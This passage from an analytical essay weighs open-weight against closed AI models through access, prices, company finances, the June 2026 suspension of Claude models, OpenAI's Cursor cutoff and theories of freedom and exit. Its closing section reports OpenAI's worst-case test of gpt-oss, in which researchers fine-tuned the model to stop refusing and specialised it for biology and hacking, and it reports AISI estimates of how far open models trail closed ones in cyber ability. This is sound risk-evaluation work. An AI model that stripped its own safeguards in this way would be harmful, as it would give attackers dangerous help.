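The better reply is to take the decision away from the developer. Shevlane suggests that governments or independent civil bodies could set the standards for who gets access, much as the law already bars shops from selling alcohol to children. He also imagines a shared service that would host many developers' models and employ experts to apply the same rules to all of them. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models (2021)* proposed that a neutral third party should choose who gets early access to a model, so that testers would not fear losing it after an unflattering report.

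An independent body could still make bad decisions, and a government might pressure it. But it could publish its criteria, give reasons for a refusal and hear appeals, and the volunteer could challenge its decisions in a way she cannot challenge a company's choice of customers. A mistaken refusal can also be corrected later, unlike a mistaken publication.

Such a body's power would depend on how many models it covers. If it controlled only models that can break into computer networks or help to design a virus, most people would never need its permission. Toh and Jain's second tier could require businesses and researchers doing ordinary work to register. That would give the body far more power, and justifying it would require correspondingly stronger evidence of danger.

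## Have closed products delivered broad access?

OpenAI defends closed products by pointing to what they do for users, so readers can test much of its argument against figures on users, prices and company finances. Most of these figures come from the companies, which choose what to disclose. Anthropic's finances are the easiest to trust, because it published them in a share prospectus, where false statements can bring legal penalties.

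### How many people closed products reach

OpenAI told reporters on 2 December 2026 that ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users and more than 100 million paying users, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). The weekly figure is about one in seven people worldwide, and it includes anyone who used the chatbot that week, whether for a single recipe or for a full day's work.

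According to OpenAI figures reported by the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026), ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in November 2023, 400 million in February 2025 and 800 million in October 2025. It took eight months to grow from 400 million to 800 million, and about a year to add the next 400 million.

The number of paying users has grown more slowly than it first appears. In February 2026 OpenAI announced more than 50 million subscribers, not counting over nine million business users, but the December figure includes business users. Paying customers made up 8.5% of weekly users in the third quarter, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). So about 1.1 billion people use ChatGPT each week without paying.

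No open-weight developer has reported a similar number of users. Z.ai's platform for its GLM models had 7.4 million registered users in August, according to Ekonomim's *Çinli yapay zekâ şirketi Z.ai’nin geliri yüzde 400 arttı*. Other people use GLM through other hosts or on their own computers, but there would have to be about 160 of them for every registered Z.ai user to match ChatGPT's weekly total.

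### Who gets less

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) studied consumer accounts from the launch in November 2022 to July 2025, using an automated system to classify a sample of conversations so that no researcher had to read them. By July 2025, about 10% of the world's adults had adopted ChatGPT. That worldwide total can hide large differences between countries, but use grew faster in lower-income countries. Early users were disproportionately men, a gap that narrowed sharply. Several of the authors worked at OpenAI, including Zoë Hitzig, who later resigned over its advertising plans.

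Faster growth in poorer countries does not necessarily mean that they are catching up. If use rises from 1% to 4% of adults in a poor country and from 20% to 40% in a rich one, it quadruples in the poor country and only doubles in the rich one, but the gap widens from 19 percentage points to 36.

Anthropic's Economic Index of September 2025 compared each country's share of Claude use with its share of the world's working-age population. Singapore's share of use was about 4.6 times its share of population, India's about a quarter, and Nigeria's about a fifth. Claude is used more for programming than ChatGPT is, so the gap may be smaller for chatbots in general. OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in China, where about a sixth of the world's people live.

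What people get also depends on whether they pay. In September 2026 OpenAI introduced dots, personal agents that run all the time, watch a user's email and calendar, and carry out tasks on websites. Mediasat reports that dots became available on the $20-a-month Plus plan in December and that OpenAI has not said whether people without a subscription will get them. A free user can ask ChatGPT how to dispute a bill, while a subscriber's dot can find the bill in her email and sign in to the company's website for her.

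Twenty dollars a month is 0.4% of a $60,000 annual income and 12% of a $2,000 one. If agents become the most useful form of AI, a free chatbot will give poorer people a smaller share of AI's benefits than it does now, even if the number of users keeps rising.

### What closed and open models cost

Open models are much cheaper than closed ones of similar ability. According to Mozilla, in August 2026 an open model scored two points below Claude Fable 5 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index at 30% of Fable 5's list price. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) cites two studies, by Demirer and colleagues and by Nagle and Yue, which found that open-weight models cost 70–90% less than equally capable closed ones.

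Prices have also fallen. Mozilla found that the lowest price for a model about as capable as GPT-4 fell roughly 60-fold over 45 months, halving about every 7.6 months. People who need only that level of ability have benefited greatly, whoever supplied the model.

It is harder to show that open rivals push down closed companies' prices. Demirer and colleagues found that the shares of open and closed models in one marketplace changed with their relative prices and abilities, which suggests that they compete for the same customers. A closed company that loses customers to a cheaper open model has a reason to cut its prices.

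*OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) reports that OpenAI's revenue grew by almost half in the third quarter of 2026, helped by new models, agents and "aggressive price cuts". But revenue at Anthropic, which also sells closed models, had passed OpenAI's for the first time a quarter earlier, so OpenAI may have been responding to Anthropic.

Pressure from open models shows most clearly in routine work. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* reported in July that businesses were moving simple coding, summarising and customer service to cheaper open-weight models and keeping premium models for harder problems. In October, OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Terra for high-volume jobs such as processing invoices, at half the price of two of its other models. The timing is consistent with OpenAI responding to competition from open models,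 but does not prove it.

Open models can become more expensive. On 16 August, DeepSeek raised the price of its models' output to between 2.3 and 4.6 times the old level, the first such increase Mozilla recorded for open models. However, other companies can host the same weights, so customers can look for a cheaper host.

If open models force prices down, buyers keep more of AI's value and developers keep less. Björkegren examined how bond markets reacted to 47 model releases. Yields on long-term US government bonds fell by about 0.1 percentage points around closed releases and rose by about as much around open ones. Investors may expect different people to gain from the two kinds of model, but Björkegren gives several other possible explanations and warns that he had little data.

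### Why buyers still pay more

Businesses pay Anthropic and OpenAI billions of dollars a month even though cheaper models are available. Mozilla's survey of professional developers helps explain why. 79% used open models, 71% used closed ones and half used both, but projects that used open models reached production (everyday use by customers) 12 percentage points less often.

The developers' most common complaints about open models were the cost of computing (27%), security, privacy or legal compliance (26%), maintenance (24%) and deployment (23%). Only 17% said the models were not good enough. Closed providers usually offer security audits, compliance with US health-privacy rules and a promise not to keep customers' data. A hospital that downloads a model has to arrange these protections itself or find a host that provides them.

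Mozilla concludes that tools rather than ability hold open models back. That conclusion suits Mozilla's interests, and some of its own data suggest that ability matters too. Fable 5 led Kimi K3 by 92 Elo points in a test of professional knowledge work, which on the usual Elo scale means it would win about 63% of direct comparisons. In a test of finding several facts in a very long text, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89% and DeepSeek V4-Pro 41%.

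A small difference in ability can justify a large difference in price. Suppose a closed model costs $1 per task and an open model costs 30 cents, but each mistake takes $50 of an employee's time to correct. The open model saves 70 cents per task, so it is cheaper overall only if it makes fewer than 1.4 extra mistakes per 100 tasks. If a mistake cost 50 cents to correct, the open model would be cheaper even if it got every task wrong. Businesses use both kinds of model because the cost of a mistake varies from job to job.

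Some of the obstacles in the survey disappear when another company hosts the open model, because developers can use it through an API, much as they use a closed one. On OpenRouter, DeepSeek overtook Google in weekly requests on 3 August, after Google had led for 51 weeks. OpenRouter attracts developers who compare models and prices, so its figures probably overstate how willing ordinary companies are to switch.

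### Who has paid for frontier models

OpenAI's third premise is that only revenue can supply the capital that frontier models need. Anthropic's accounts are a good test because they cover its growth from almost no revenue to more than OpenAI's. The table combines figures from Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026) and Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) with press reports on OpenAI. It also includes the published results of MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers of open-weight models. MiniMax (2026) reported its own figures, and Z.ai's are from 北京商报's *透视大模型双雄中报* (2026).

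| Company and period | Revenue | Loss | Share of costs that revenue covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2024 | $0.39 billion | $2.98 billion | 11% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.59 billion | $8.06 billion | 36% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $16.3 billion | $0.69 billion | 96% |
| OpenAI, third quarter of 2026 | $10 billion | $10.9 billion | 48% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2026 | $0.14 billion | $0.29 billion | 33% |
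| MiniMax, first half of 2026 | $0.12 billion | $0.29 billion | 28% |

The last column divides revenue by revenue plus loss. The comparison is rough because Anthropic's figures are operating losses, OpenAI's is an adjusted operating loss that leaves out some expenses, and the Chinese companies' are adjusted net losses. Anthropic's widely reported net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026 was mostly an accounting charge that reflected the rise in its valuation.

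Customers paid for only about a tenth of Anthropic's costs in 2024, and investors covered most of the rest. Amazon's total investment has since reached about $18 billion, and Google's about $23 billion. So Anthropic built frontier models for years before its revenue came close to covering their cost.

The accounts also support OpenAI's reply that investment is an advance on revenue. Since the end of 2025, Anthropic has committed to spending $417 billion on computing over periods of up to 20 years. It had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments in June, so it will need very large sales to pay for the rest. Amodei has said the company could go bankrupt if growth were even a year slower than he expected.

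### Whether that revenue needs closed weights

The fourth premise is that publishing the weights would destroy the developer's revenue, because other hosts would charge less. Z.ai is a counterexample. It publishes the weights of its leading models, yet in the first half of 2026 it earned 86.5% of its revenue from cloud services, mainly its API, up from 15.2% a year earlier. Many customers who could have downloaded a GLM model paid Z.ai to run it instead.

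Li Di, founder of the AI company Nextie, told 北京商报 that every word a model produces uses computing power and electricity, so selling access resembles renting out cloud computers. A developer can earn money from that service without exclusive control of the model.

Companies that publish their models' weights may earn much less per sale, however. Z.ai kept 26.4% of its revenue after the direct costs of its services, down from 50% a year earlier, and MiniMax kept 17.9%, up from 12.1%. Anthropic had about 45% left after paying for all its computing, including training. Publishing weights may force prices down towards the cost of running the model, which would explain the lower margins. But Z.ai's margin also fell because it moved from installing models on customers' computers to hosting them.

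The difference in scale is far greater. Z.ai spent 2.1 billion yuan, about $0.3 billion, on research and development in the first half of 2026, according to The Standard's *China's Zhipu AI revenue quintuples in first half, loss narrows* (2026). Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing alone in the same six months, so Z.ai's research and development spending would have paid for about six days of Anthropic's computing.

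Z.ai's sales are growing quickly. Its annualised revenue had reached $1.6 billion by the end of August, while Anthropic's had passed $65 billion a month earlier. If Z.ai keeps growing, it will show whether hosted access to open models can pay for much larger training runs.

Openness is only one possible reason these companies are small. US export controls limit the chips they can buy, and rivals in China keep cutting prices. Z.ai told investors that a shortage of computing power was limiting its growth and sometimes made its service worse at busy times. A closed Chinese start-up would have the same problems. A fair test would compare two developers that had similar hardware and customers but differed in whether they published their weights.

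It is also unclear whether open-weight developers could lead the frontier. Kimi K3 debuted first in a ranking of models for building websites, so an open model can lead in a particular field. Overall, though, open models have trailed the closed leaders by several months, and Amodei says that distillation helps Chinese developers stay close. If he is right, part of these developers' progress depends on closed models that others paid to develop, and their low costs don't show what leading would cost.

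Companies can also fund open models with income from other lines of business. Nvidia develops its Nemotron models partly to sell more chips. Z.ai is considering agreements under which foreign cloud companies would host its models and share the revenue. Developers can earn money from both arrangements without closing their weights, but neither has yet funded a model that leads the field in capability.

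### Who pays for the free users

OpenAI's fifth premise is that revenue from closed models pays for access for people who cannot afford them. OpenAI provides free service on an enormous scale, but its revenue covered less than half of its costs in the third quarter of 2026. Its published figures don't separate the cost of serving free users from the cost of research, so subscribers and businesses may be paying for the free service while investors fund the research, or investors may be paying for some of both.

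Advertising contributes little so far. On 31 August OpenAI announced that ChatGPT's advertisements were bringing in $1 billion a year at the current rate. That is about $1 a year per free user, which is *a* in the earlier inequality, while a Plus subscriber pays $240 a year. The figure will probably rise, because advertising had been running for less than 200 days and was available in just over 40 countries. OpenAI has not published *c*, the cost of serving a free user, but unless it is very low, advertising alone cannot yet pay for the free service.

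Anthropic shows that a company can make money from closed weights without reaching nearly as many people as OpenAI. Its third-quarter revenue was about $17 billion, compared with OpenAI's $10 billion, although Anthropic counts some sales through partners in full, while OpenAI counts only its share. When Anthropic went public, it disclosed only about 40 million customers. Nearly 12,000 organisations each spend at least $100,000 a year with it, and its five largest customers provide about a quarter of its revenue. Both companies keep their weights closed, but only OpenAI has built its business around a free product for everyone.

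### What happened in June 2026

Broad access also has to be reliable. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Within days President Trump issued a directive that barred foreign nationals from using them, and Anthropic took both models offline to comply, according to ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026). Officials feared that people could use such models to attack computer networks.

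Sam Altman discussed the release of OpenAI's new flagship model, GPT-5.6 Sol, with US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, and on 26 June OpenAI announced that only a small group of partners would get the model at first. The government had individually approved each of the roughly 20 partners, according to *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to 20 government-approved partners in restricted preview* (Constantin, 2026). Participation in Trump's testing scheme was officially voluntary.

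OpenAI complied but objected, saying it did not believe "this kind of government access process should become the long-term default". It expected to widen access within weeks. Fable and Mythos returned after nearly three weeks, and by August both Fable 5 and Sol were on general sale at published prices.

Alex Stamos, a security expert at Stanford who also works for an AI security company, criticised the action against Anthropic. He had reviewed an analysis of research on Fable by Amazon, Anthropic's main cloud provider, and found no risks beyond those of other publicly available models, including Chinese ones. If he is right, the suspension took a model away from legitimate users without denying attackers much.

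These events matter for a company that promises access to everyone. A single directive from one government barred everyone who is not American, about 96% of the world's people, from two of the best models. Americans lost access too, although the directive was not aimed at them. Even customers who carefully followed Anthropic's rules could do nothing to prevent this.

The interruption was serious but limited. A service that is down for 20 days in a year is available 94.5% of the time, which might be tolerable for a student but not for a hospital. Anthropic took only two models offline, and ChatGPT kept running.

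The events also do not show that publishing the weights of Fable 5 would have solved the problem. If the government had acted before the release, it could have tried to stop publication too. Nobody can recall published weights, so officials who worried about attackers might act earlier against an open model than a closed one. A customer who wanted protection in June needed a copy of an older or weaker model that somebody had already published.

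Open-weight developers' own services can also fail to meet demand. Scientific American reported that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions in July, three days after it unveiled Kimi K3, because it had run out of computing capacity. Moonshot then published the weights, which let customers use the model on other companies' computers.

### A verdict on each premise

1. **Everyone should benefit from advanced AI.** This is a moral premise, so figures on users and revenue cannot test it.
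2. **People benefit from AI mainly by using it: unknown.** More than a billion people choose to use ChatGPT each week, which suggests that they find it useful. To test the premise, researchers would have to compare how much people gain from their own use with how much they gain from its use by doctors, scientists and employers.
3. **Only revenue can supply the capital: unsupported as worded.** Investors paid for most of Anthropic's early models. The figures do support a weaker claim, that private investors supply this much money only because they expect revenue later.
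4. **That revenue requires closed weights: unknown.** Z.ai and MiniMax earn money by hosting open models, but neither covers its costs or spends nearly as much as the leaders. The premise would be false if a developer published its best model and still earned enough to train the next frontier model.
5. **The revenue pays for free or cheap use: partly supported.** OpenAI serves about 1.1 billion people without charge, but it still relies on investors and keeps its agents for subscribers. Anthropic earns more and reaches far fewer people, so closed weights do not produce this result by themselves.

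## Is being able to use a model enough without control over it?

In OpenAI's argument for closed products, each of ChatGPT's 1.1 billion free weekly users counts as a success, though none of them has any control over the service. Someone who thinks access should include some say in how a model behaves and whether it stays available would count them differently. Better figures on users and prices won't settle this, because the disagreement is about what people are owed.

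### Why use might be enough

On one view, being able to use a model is enough if it makes people's lives better. A tenant who used a chatbot to write a complaint is better off whoever owns the model, and a copy of its weights would not have helped her. People also rely on waterworks, banks and surgeons without controlling them. Patients want a hospital to treat them well, and few would be better off owning a share of it.

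Control also takes work. Someone who runs her own model has to secure, update and repair it, while a provider does this for all its customers. Most people benefit more from a good service than from model weights they cannot use.

People who hold this view can still object to an unreliable provider. Suppose a hosted model is worth 100 units a year to someone, but there is a 2% chance that the provider cuts her off and leaves her with nothing. Its expected value is then 98 units. If a weaker model on her own computer is worth 80, the hosted model is the better choice unless the chance of losing access is above 20%.

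The disagreement between the two sides is clearest in a hypothetical case where two services have the same quality, price and reliability, but only one gives customers a legal right to keep their access. The other service's provider may drop any customer at any time, but never does. If only people's welfare matters, the services are equally good, except that customers without the legal right may worry more.

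### Freedom as non-domination

The philosopher Philip Pettit would say that customers of the second service are freer. In *Republicanism* (1997) he defined freedom as non-domination. One person dominates another when they can interfere arbitrarily in the other's choices, meaning that nothing forces them to respect the other's interests. Pettit's standard example is a slave with a kindly master, who is unfree even if the master never interferes, because the slave still lives by the master's permission.

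Pettit does not object to all interference. A tax takes people's money, but it does not dominate them if they share control over the government that sets it. So he would object that users have no control over a provider's rules or how it applies them, not that the provider has rules.

The philosophers Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer disagree with Pettit and think a person's freedom depends on how likely interference is. A company with a reputation to protect is unlikely to cut off a paying customer for no reason, so in their view the customer loses very little freedom.

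Pettit objects that this kind of view would let people make themselves freer by pleasing the powerful. Suppose a start-up that depends on one company's model drops a competing product and keeps quiet about a fault it has found. Its access is now safer, but it would be odd to call the start-up freer. I find no equally good example for someone who uses a chatbot for recipes, because the provider has no reason to care what she cooks.

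According to Frank Lovett's *A General Theory of Domination and Justice* (2010), domination requires dependence, an imbalance of power and the ability to use that power arbitrarily. Dependence is greater when leaving is harder. The recipe user can switch chatbots in five minutes, but a hospital that has spent two years building its records around one model cannot, so the same provider has far more power over the hospital.

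### How Cursor nearly lost OpenAI's models

Cursor is a code editor that lets developers choose between several companies' models. SpaceX, Elon Musk's company, completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor on 14 August 2026. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying its models to Cursor and proposed 12 November as the final day.

OpenAI explained in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it could not be confident SpaceX would obey its terms, because Twitter, now part of SpaceX, had broken a contract with OpenAI after Musk bought it. Musk had also admitted in court that his AI company xAI, now also part of SpaceX, had violated OpenAI's terms. According to Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition*, xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to train its own.

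Cursor's contract gave OpenAI a limited time to cancel after a change of owner. OpenAI gave the longest notice the contract allowed, 76 days, but said it would not provide new models during that period. Michael Truell, Cursor's chief executive, responded that his company had trusted OpenAI's platform to be "neutral infrastructure", as Channel Insider's *OpenAI to Cut Cursor Off From Its Models After SpaceX Acquisition* reported.

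Instead of cutting Cursor off, OpenAI extended its access on 12 November without setting a new end date, and the two companies announced a new agreement on 2 December. *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Cursor, by then renamed Grok Build, now offers the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra. OpenAI said the deal included stronger protections against misuse of its models and their outputs. It has not explained the reversal, but TechCrunch guessed that it wanted the revenue before listing its shares, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*.

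If only welfare matters, this was a small problem. Developers using Cursor kept the OpenAI models they already had, and after a cutoff they could still have used them by paying OpenAI directly for API access. Their main loss was apparently having to wait about three months for Astra inside the editor.

The good outcome would not reassure Pettit, since a kind master can also relent. OpenAI said the decision would affect developers most, but they were not parties to the contract and had no say in August or in December. The contract limited when OpenAI could cancel, but as OpenAI describes the clause, a change of owner was enough, so it did not have to prove its suspicions to anyone first.

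OpenAI also had a commercial interest in the decision because it sells a rival coding tool, Codex. IDC (2026), a market research firm, argued that withdrawing the models would strengthen Codex and turn access to models into a competitive weapon. OpenAI's stated reasons may still have been sincere, since Musk's admission gave it reason to distrust his companies and withdrawing the models would have meant giving up sales. But a customer in Cursor's position can't easily tell whether a refusal is justified or just serves the provider's commercial interests.

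Cursor did not depend much on OpenAI. Truell said OpenAI's models accounted for about 5% of its traffic, and Anthropic promised to keep adding computing power for Claude in Cursor. Cursor also had its own model, Composer 2, which it had made by further training Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5, as Willison (2026) noted in March. A smaller company whose only product ran on GPT would have had 76 days to rebuild it.

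### Exit and voice

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished two ways people can respond when an organisation serves them badly. They can leave, which he called "exit", or try to change the organisation from within, which he called "voice". A parent, for example, can move her child to another school or stand for the school's governing board.

Open weights let customers take the same model elsewhere if a host raises its prices or changes its rules. Public governance gives people a say in how a model is provided, for example through a law on when providers may cut customers off. Someone who downloads a model gains no influence over its next version, however, and someone who helps write the rules for a closed model still cannot move it to another host.

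Users of closed models can sometimes influence a company's decisions, but the company can also ignore them. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users complained, and OpenAI restored the older model for paying customers within days. In February 2026 it removed GPT-4o again and did not restore it, despite complaints. If users had been able to download the model, they could have kept using it both times.

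Exit can also weaken voice. Hirschman noticed that Nigeria's railways remained bad even though they faced competition from lorries. The customers who cared most about good service, and would have complained loudest, were the first to switch to lorries. If banks and large hospitals move to their own copies of open models, the people left on closed chatbots will lose their most influential allies. But a company may listen more carefully to a customer who can credibly threaten to leave. Which effect is stronger depends on how much the company minds losing those customers.

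Exit in Hirschman's sense also assumes that the customer chooses to leave. European rules on switching between cloud services likewise protect customers who leave a provider, but not those whose provider stops serving them, as The Next Web's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026) pointed out. A downloaded model helps in both situations.

### Who could run Kimi K3

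Exit is worth little to someone who has nowhere to run the model. Most of Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights are stored at about 4 bits each, or half a byte. The memory they need is therefore about

2.8 trillion × 4 ÷ 8 = 1.4 trillion bytes, or 1.4 terabytes

A common data-centre processor has 80 gigabytes of memory, so holding the 1,400 gigabytes of weights would take 18 of them.

The real requirement is higher. Hyperstack, a company that rents out such processors, measured the released files at 1,561 gigabytes, which need 20 processors to hold them. The extra size probably comes from scaling factors and from parts of the model that Moonshot stored more precisely. The processors also need memory for the text they are processing. NVIDIA's *Kimi-K3* lists setups for one copy of the model with 32 H200 processors or 16 of the newer GB200s. A user's report on Hugging Face, *Kimi-K3 on 16× H200 141GB*,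 describes running the model on 16 H200s. Northflank, another hosting company, says Moonshot recommends 64 or more processors for serving many customers.

If renting one H200 costs $3 an hour, sixteen would cost $48 an hour, or about $420,000 a year. Moonshot charges $15 for every million tokens that K3 produces through its API, so someone who has the model write 10,000 tokens a day, roughly 7,500 words, would pay about $55 a year. Around 7,700 such people would have to share the hardware for it to be as cheap as the API. This leaves out the API's charge for reading text, which would lower the number, and the wages of the people who maintain the machines, which would raise it.

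So the weights of K3 give direct control mainly to companies, governments and a few other organisations of that size. Families could not run the model, though a university could run it for its students.

Individuals can do better with older or smaller models. Willison describes a developer who ran Kimi K2 Thinking, which has a trillion weights, at about 15 tokens a second on two Apple computers that together cost around $20,000. Another person ran the similarly large Kimi K2.5 on a single machine with 128 gigabytes of memory, but at only 1.7 tokens a second. A 500-word answer takes about 45 seconds on the two computers and more than six minutes on the single machine.

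Developers are also making better models that need less hardware. *K2-Horizon* (2026) presents an open-source model with 375 billion weights, which at 4 bits each would fit on three 80-gigabyte processors. In its developers' own tests, it came first among five open-weight models on two benchmarks and second on eight more.

Size still helps, though. *JFinBench* (2026) tested nine open-weight models on Japanese financial exams and found a correlation of 0.82 between size and score. K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 3.5 points higher than K3 but is just as large. People who want control over the best open model will probably still need a room full of processors, while those content with last year's abilities will need less and less hardware.

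### What stays concentrated

David Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah West made a broader version of this objection in *Nature* in 2024. They accept that open models can be easier to examine, reuse and adapt. But they argue that openness alone does not disperse power, because a few companies still hold most of the data and computing power needed to build AI and offer it widely. Whittaker runs the messaging service Signal, and West helps lead the AI Now Institute, which campaigns against the concentration of power in technology. They are advocates on this issue but do not sell AI models.

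They add that openness can even strengthen large companies. Meta created PyTorch, free software that many developers use to build models. When outsiders improve PyTorch or write programs that work with it, Meta can use their work in its own products. Many of these outsiders then rent computers from Amazon, Microsoft or Google to run what they build.

Even leading developers depend on others for computing. Clubic, again relying on TechCrunch, says Anthropic reportedly pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month to use its data centres. SpaceX also makes Grok, which competes with Anthropic's Claude. If a company as rich as Anthropic has to rent from a rival, a small developer with a downloaded model is unlikely to be independent.

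Supporters of open weights can reply that a choice of hosts still limits what each one can do. A provider can overcharge a customer only until leaving becomes cheaper. If leaving costs S and the customer expects to use the service for T more months, that limit is about S ÷ T a month. For example, if rewriting and retesting software for a different model costs $60,000, a customer who expects to stay for a year could be overcharged by up to $5,000 a month by the only provider of a closed model. If moving an open model to another host costs $2,000, its host could overcharge the same customer by only about $167 a month.

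This is a good reply for existing models. Seven providers were offering K3 through OpenRouter on the day Moonshot released the weights, so a customer dropped by one could switch to another. However, competition had not lowered the price, as Willison found that most of the seven charged the same as Moonshot.

Moonshot's licence may be part of the reason, because larger hosts need a separate agreement with the company. Interconnected, a newsletter on technology and China, calls the revenue threshold "comically low", since almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it. If Moonshot can refuse or end those agreements, it still has some power over which hosts its customers can use. DeepSeek has no such power over hosts of the models it publishes under the MIT licence.

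Having a choice of hosts doesn't give users control over future models. All seven companies can run K3, but they depend on Moonshot, or another developer with enormous computing power, to make something better. Widder and her co-authors are therefore mostly right that such developers shape the next model, although supporters of open weights are mostly right that no single company can take away the current one.

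### Public and community models

People who want both exit and voice can also build models under public or community control. Two public universities and the national supercomputing centre in Switzerland built the Swiss national model, Apertus, and released it in September 2025. They trained it on text in more than a thousand languages. The larger version has 70 billion weights. Stored at 4 bits each, they take up about 35 gigabytes, so the model fits on a single data-centre processor.

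Swiss voters have some indirect say over Apertus because they elect the parliament that funds those institutions, though nobody votes on what goes into a training run. People elsewhere have no vote, but they can download the weights, data and code and continue developing the model independently.

A country like Switzerland would find it hard to pay for a public frontier model. At the rate Anthropic spent on computing in the first half of 2026, a year of computing would cost roughly a sixth of the Swiss federal government's annual spending. A group of countries could afford such a model, but they would have to agree on who controls it, and each citizen would have even less say.

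Models for particular needs are much cheaper. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, wanted software to transcribe the Māori language. It held a competition in which about 2,500 people read sentences aloud, producing some 310 hours of labelled speech in ten days, as Karen Hao reported in MIT Technology Review in 2022. That was enough to train a speech recogniser.

Te Hiku holds the recordings as a guardian for the people who gave them and has not published them. Its licence lets others use them only for purposes that benefit Māori, so the community has a good deal of control without open release. Te Hiku's staff later criticised OpenAI for training its speech model Whisper on more than a thousand hours of te reo audio without asking the community. Whisper's weights are public, so anyone could download the model, but Māori speakers had no say in whether OpenAI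 used their language to build it.

Te Hiku still trained its models on Nvidia's processors, so it depends on the same hardware as other developers. It also needed only a narrow tool, whereas a community that wants an assistant able to write software or advise a doctor in its own language would have to adapt a large model that somebody else built.

### Regulating providers like utilities

Most households have no control over their electricity company, but it usually cannot cut them off just because it dislikes them. The law may require it to serve everyone on similar terms, justify its prices and give warning before disconnecting anyone. American law professors Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman have proposed similar rules for parts of the AI industry, including a duty not to discriminate between customers.

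This could answer much of Pettit's complaint. He objects to unchecked power, and a provider's power is no longer unchecked if it has to give reasons to an independent regulator. In the Cursor case, OpenAI would have had to present its evidence about Musk's companies to the regulator, which could have kept the service running while it decided and might well have ruled in OpenAI's favor.

A duty to serve would need exceptions, because a provider has to be able to close the account of someone planning an attack, sometimes within minutes. The rules could allow that and give the customer a right to appeal afterwards. Deciding what counts as misuse would be harder than deciding whether a household has paid its utility bill.

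Price controls suit AI less well than electricity. Electricity is much the same product from year to year, but the price of a given level of AI ability has been falling fast. By the time a regulator had worked out a fair price, it would probably be too high. Heavy rules could also favour the largest companies, which can afford the lawyers, and leave customers with fewer providers to choose from.

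Unlike electricity companies, AI providers also control the content of their service. A model's developer decides which questions it answers and how it treats disputed subjects. If a regulator took over those decisions, the government would have that power over what users read instead of the company. A narrower rule would require developers to publish their policies and give notice of changes, but let them decide what the policies are.

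A national regulator also wouldn't protect people from its own government, or give foreigners much say. The US order that took Claude Fable 5 offline for nearly three weeks in June 2026 came from the same government that would regulate Anthropic as a utility. A clinic in Nigeria, unlike an American customer, couldn't vote against that government or challenge it in court. A copy of an older open model on a rented server might protect the clinic better than any US rule.

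## Do open weights help attackers more than defenders?

Whether publishing a model's weights helps attackers or defenders more depends on what each side could already do and how quickly defenders can use what they learn. Most studies so far measure only what a model adds to attackers' abilities.

### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

Developers of open-weight models used to report mainly how often a model refused dangerous requests. Refusal rates are a poor measure of what someone could do with a downloaded copy, because that person can remove the safeguards. So before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers tried to make the most dangerous version of the model they could, as Wallace, Watkins and colleagues describe in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025).

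They imagined an attacker with real expertise in AI and at least a million dollars for computing, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They trained one version of gpt-oss-120b to stop refusing requests, then trained another for biology, with a web browser and expert data, and another for hacking, on 264 puzzles from hacking competitions.

The researchers compared these versions with o3, then one of OpenAI's best closed models. OpenAI had rated o3 below "High" risk in both fields. In biology, "High" means a model could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

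The biology version of gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of the four main tests and did worse on the other three. It was generally the best of the open-weight models tested. But without the extra training, another open-weight model usually scored about as well as gpt-oss. The hacking version scored below o3 on every test, and the extra training barely improved it. On five simulated computer networks, no model, including o3, succeeded without hints.

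OpenAI's internal safety advisers concluded that even the altered model did not reach "High" in either field, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). OpenAI was judging its own product and wanted to release it. However, the researchers gave the extra training to gpt-oss but not to its open-weight rivals, so they probably overestimated how much danger gpt-oss added compared with them.

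The tests may also have understated the danger because the training sets were small, the software around the model was basic, and most of the biology tests used harmless questions as stand-ins for dangerous ones. An attacker might also make up for the model's lack of skill by running it many times. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level hacking puzzle to solve 75% of them. An attacker could make that many attempts on a private copy of open-source code, but doing so on a live system would probably attract attention.

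The study is good evidence that releasing gpt-oss added little risk in August 2025. It cannot show the same for later models, and it anticipates that even small open-weight models might eventually reach "High".

### How far open models trail in hacking

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that doesn't sell models, published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The paper estimates that the best open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed ones, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

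The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks. Someone like a data analyst could do the easiest, while the hardest usually require a specialist with ten years' experience. Each model attempted each task five times. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

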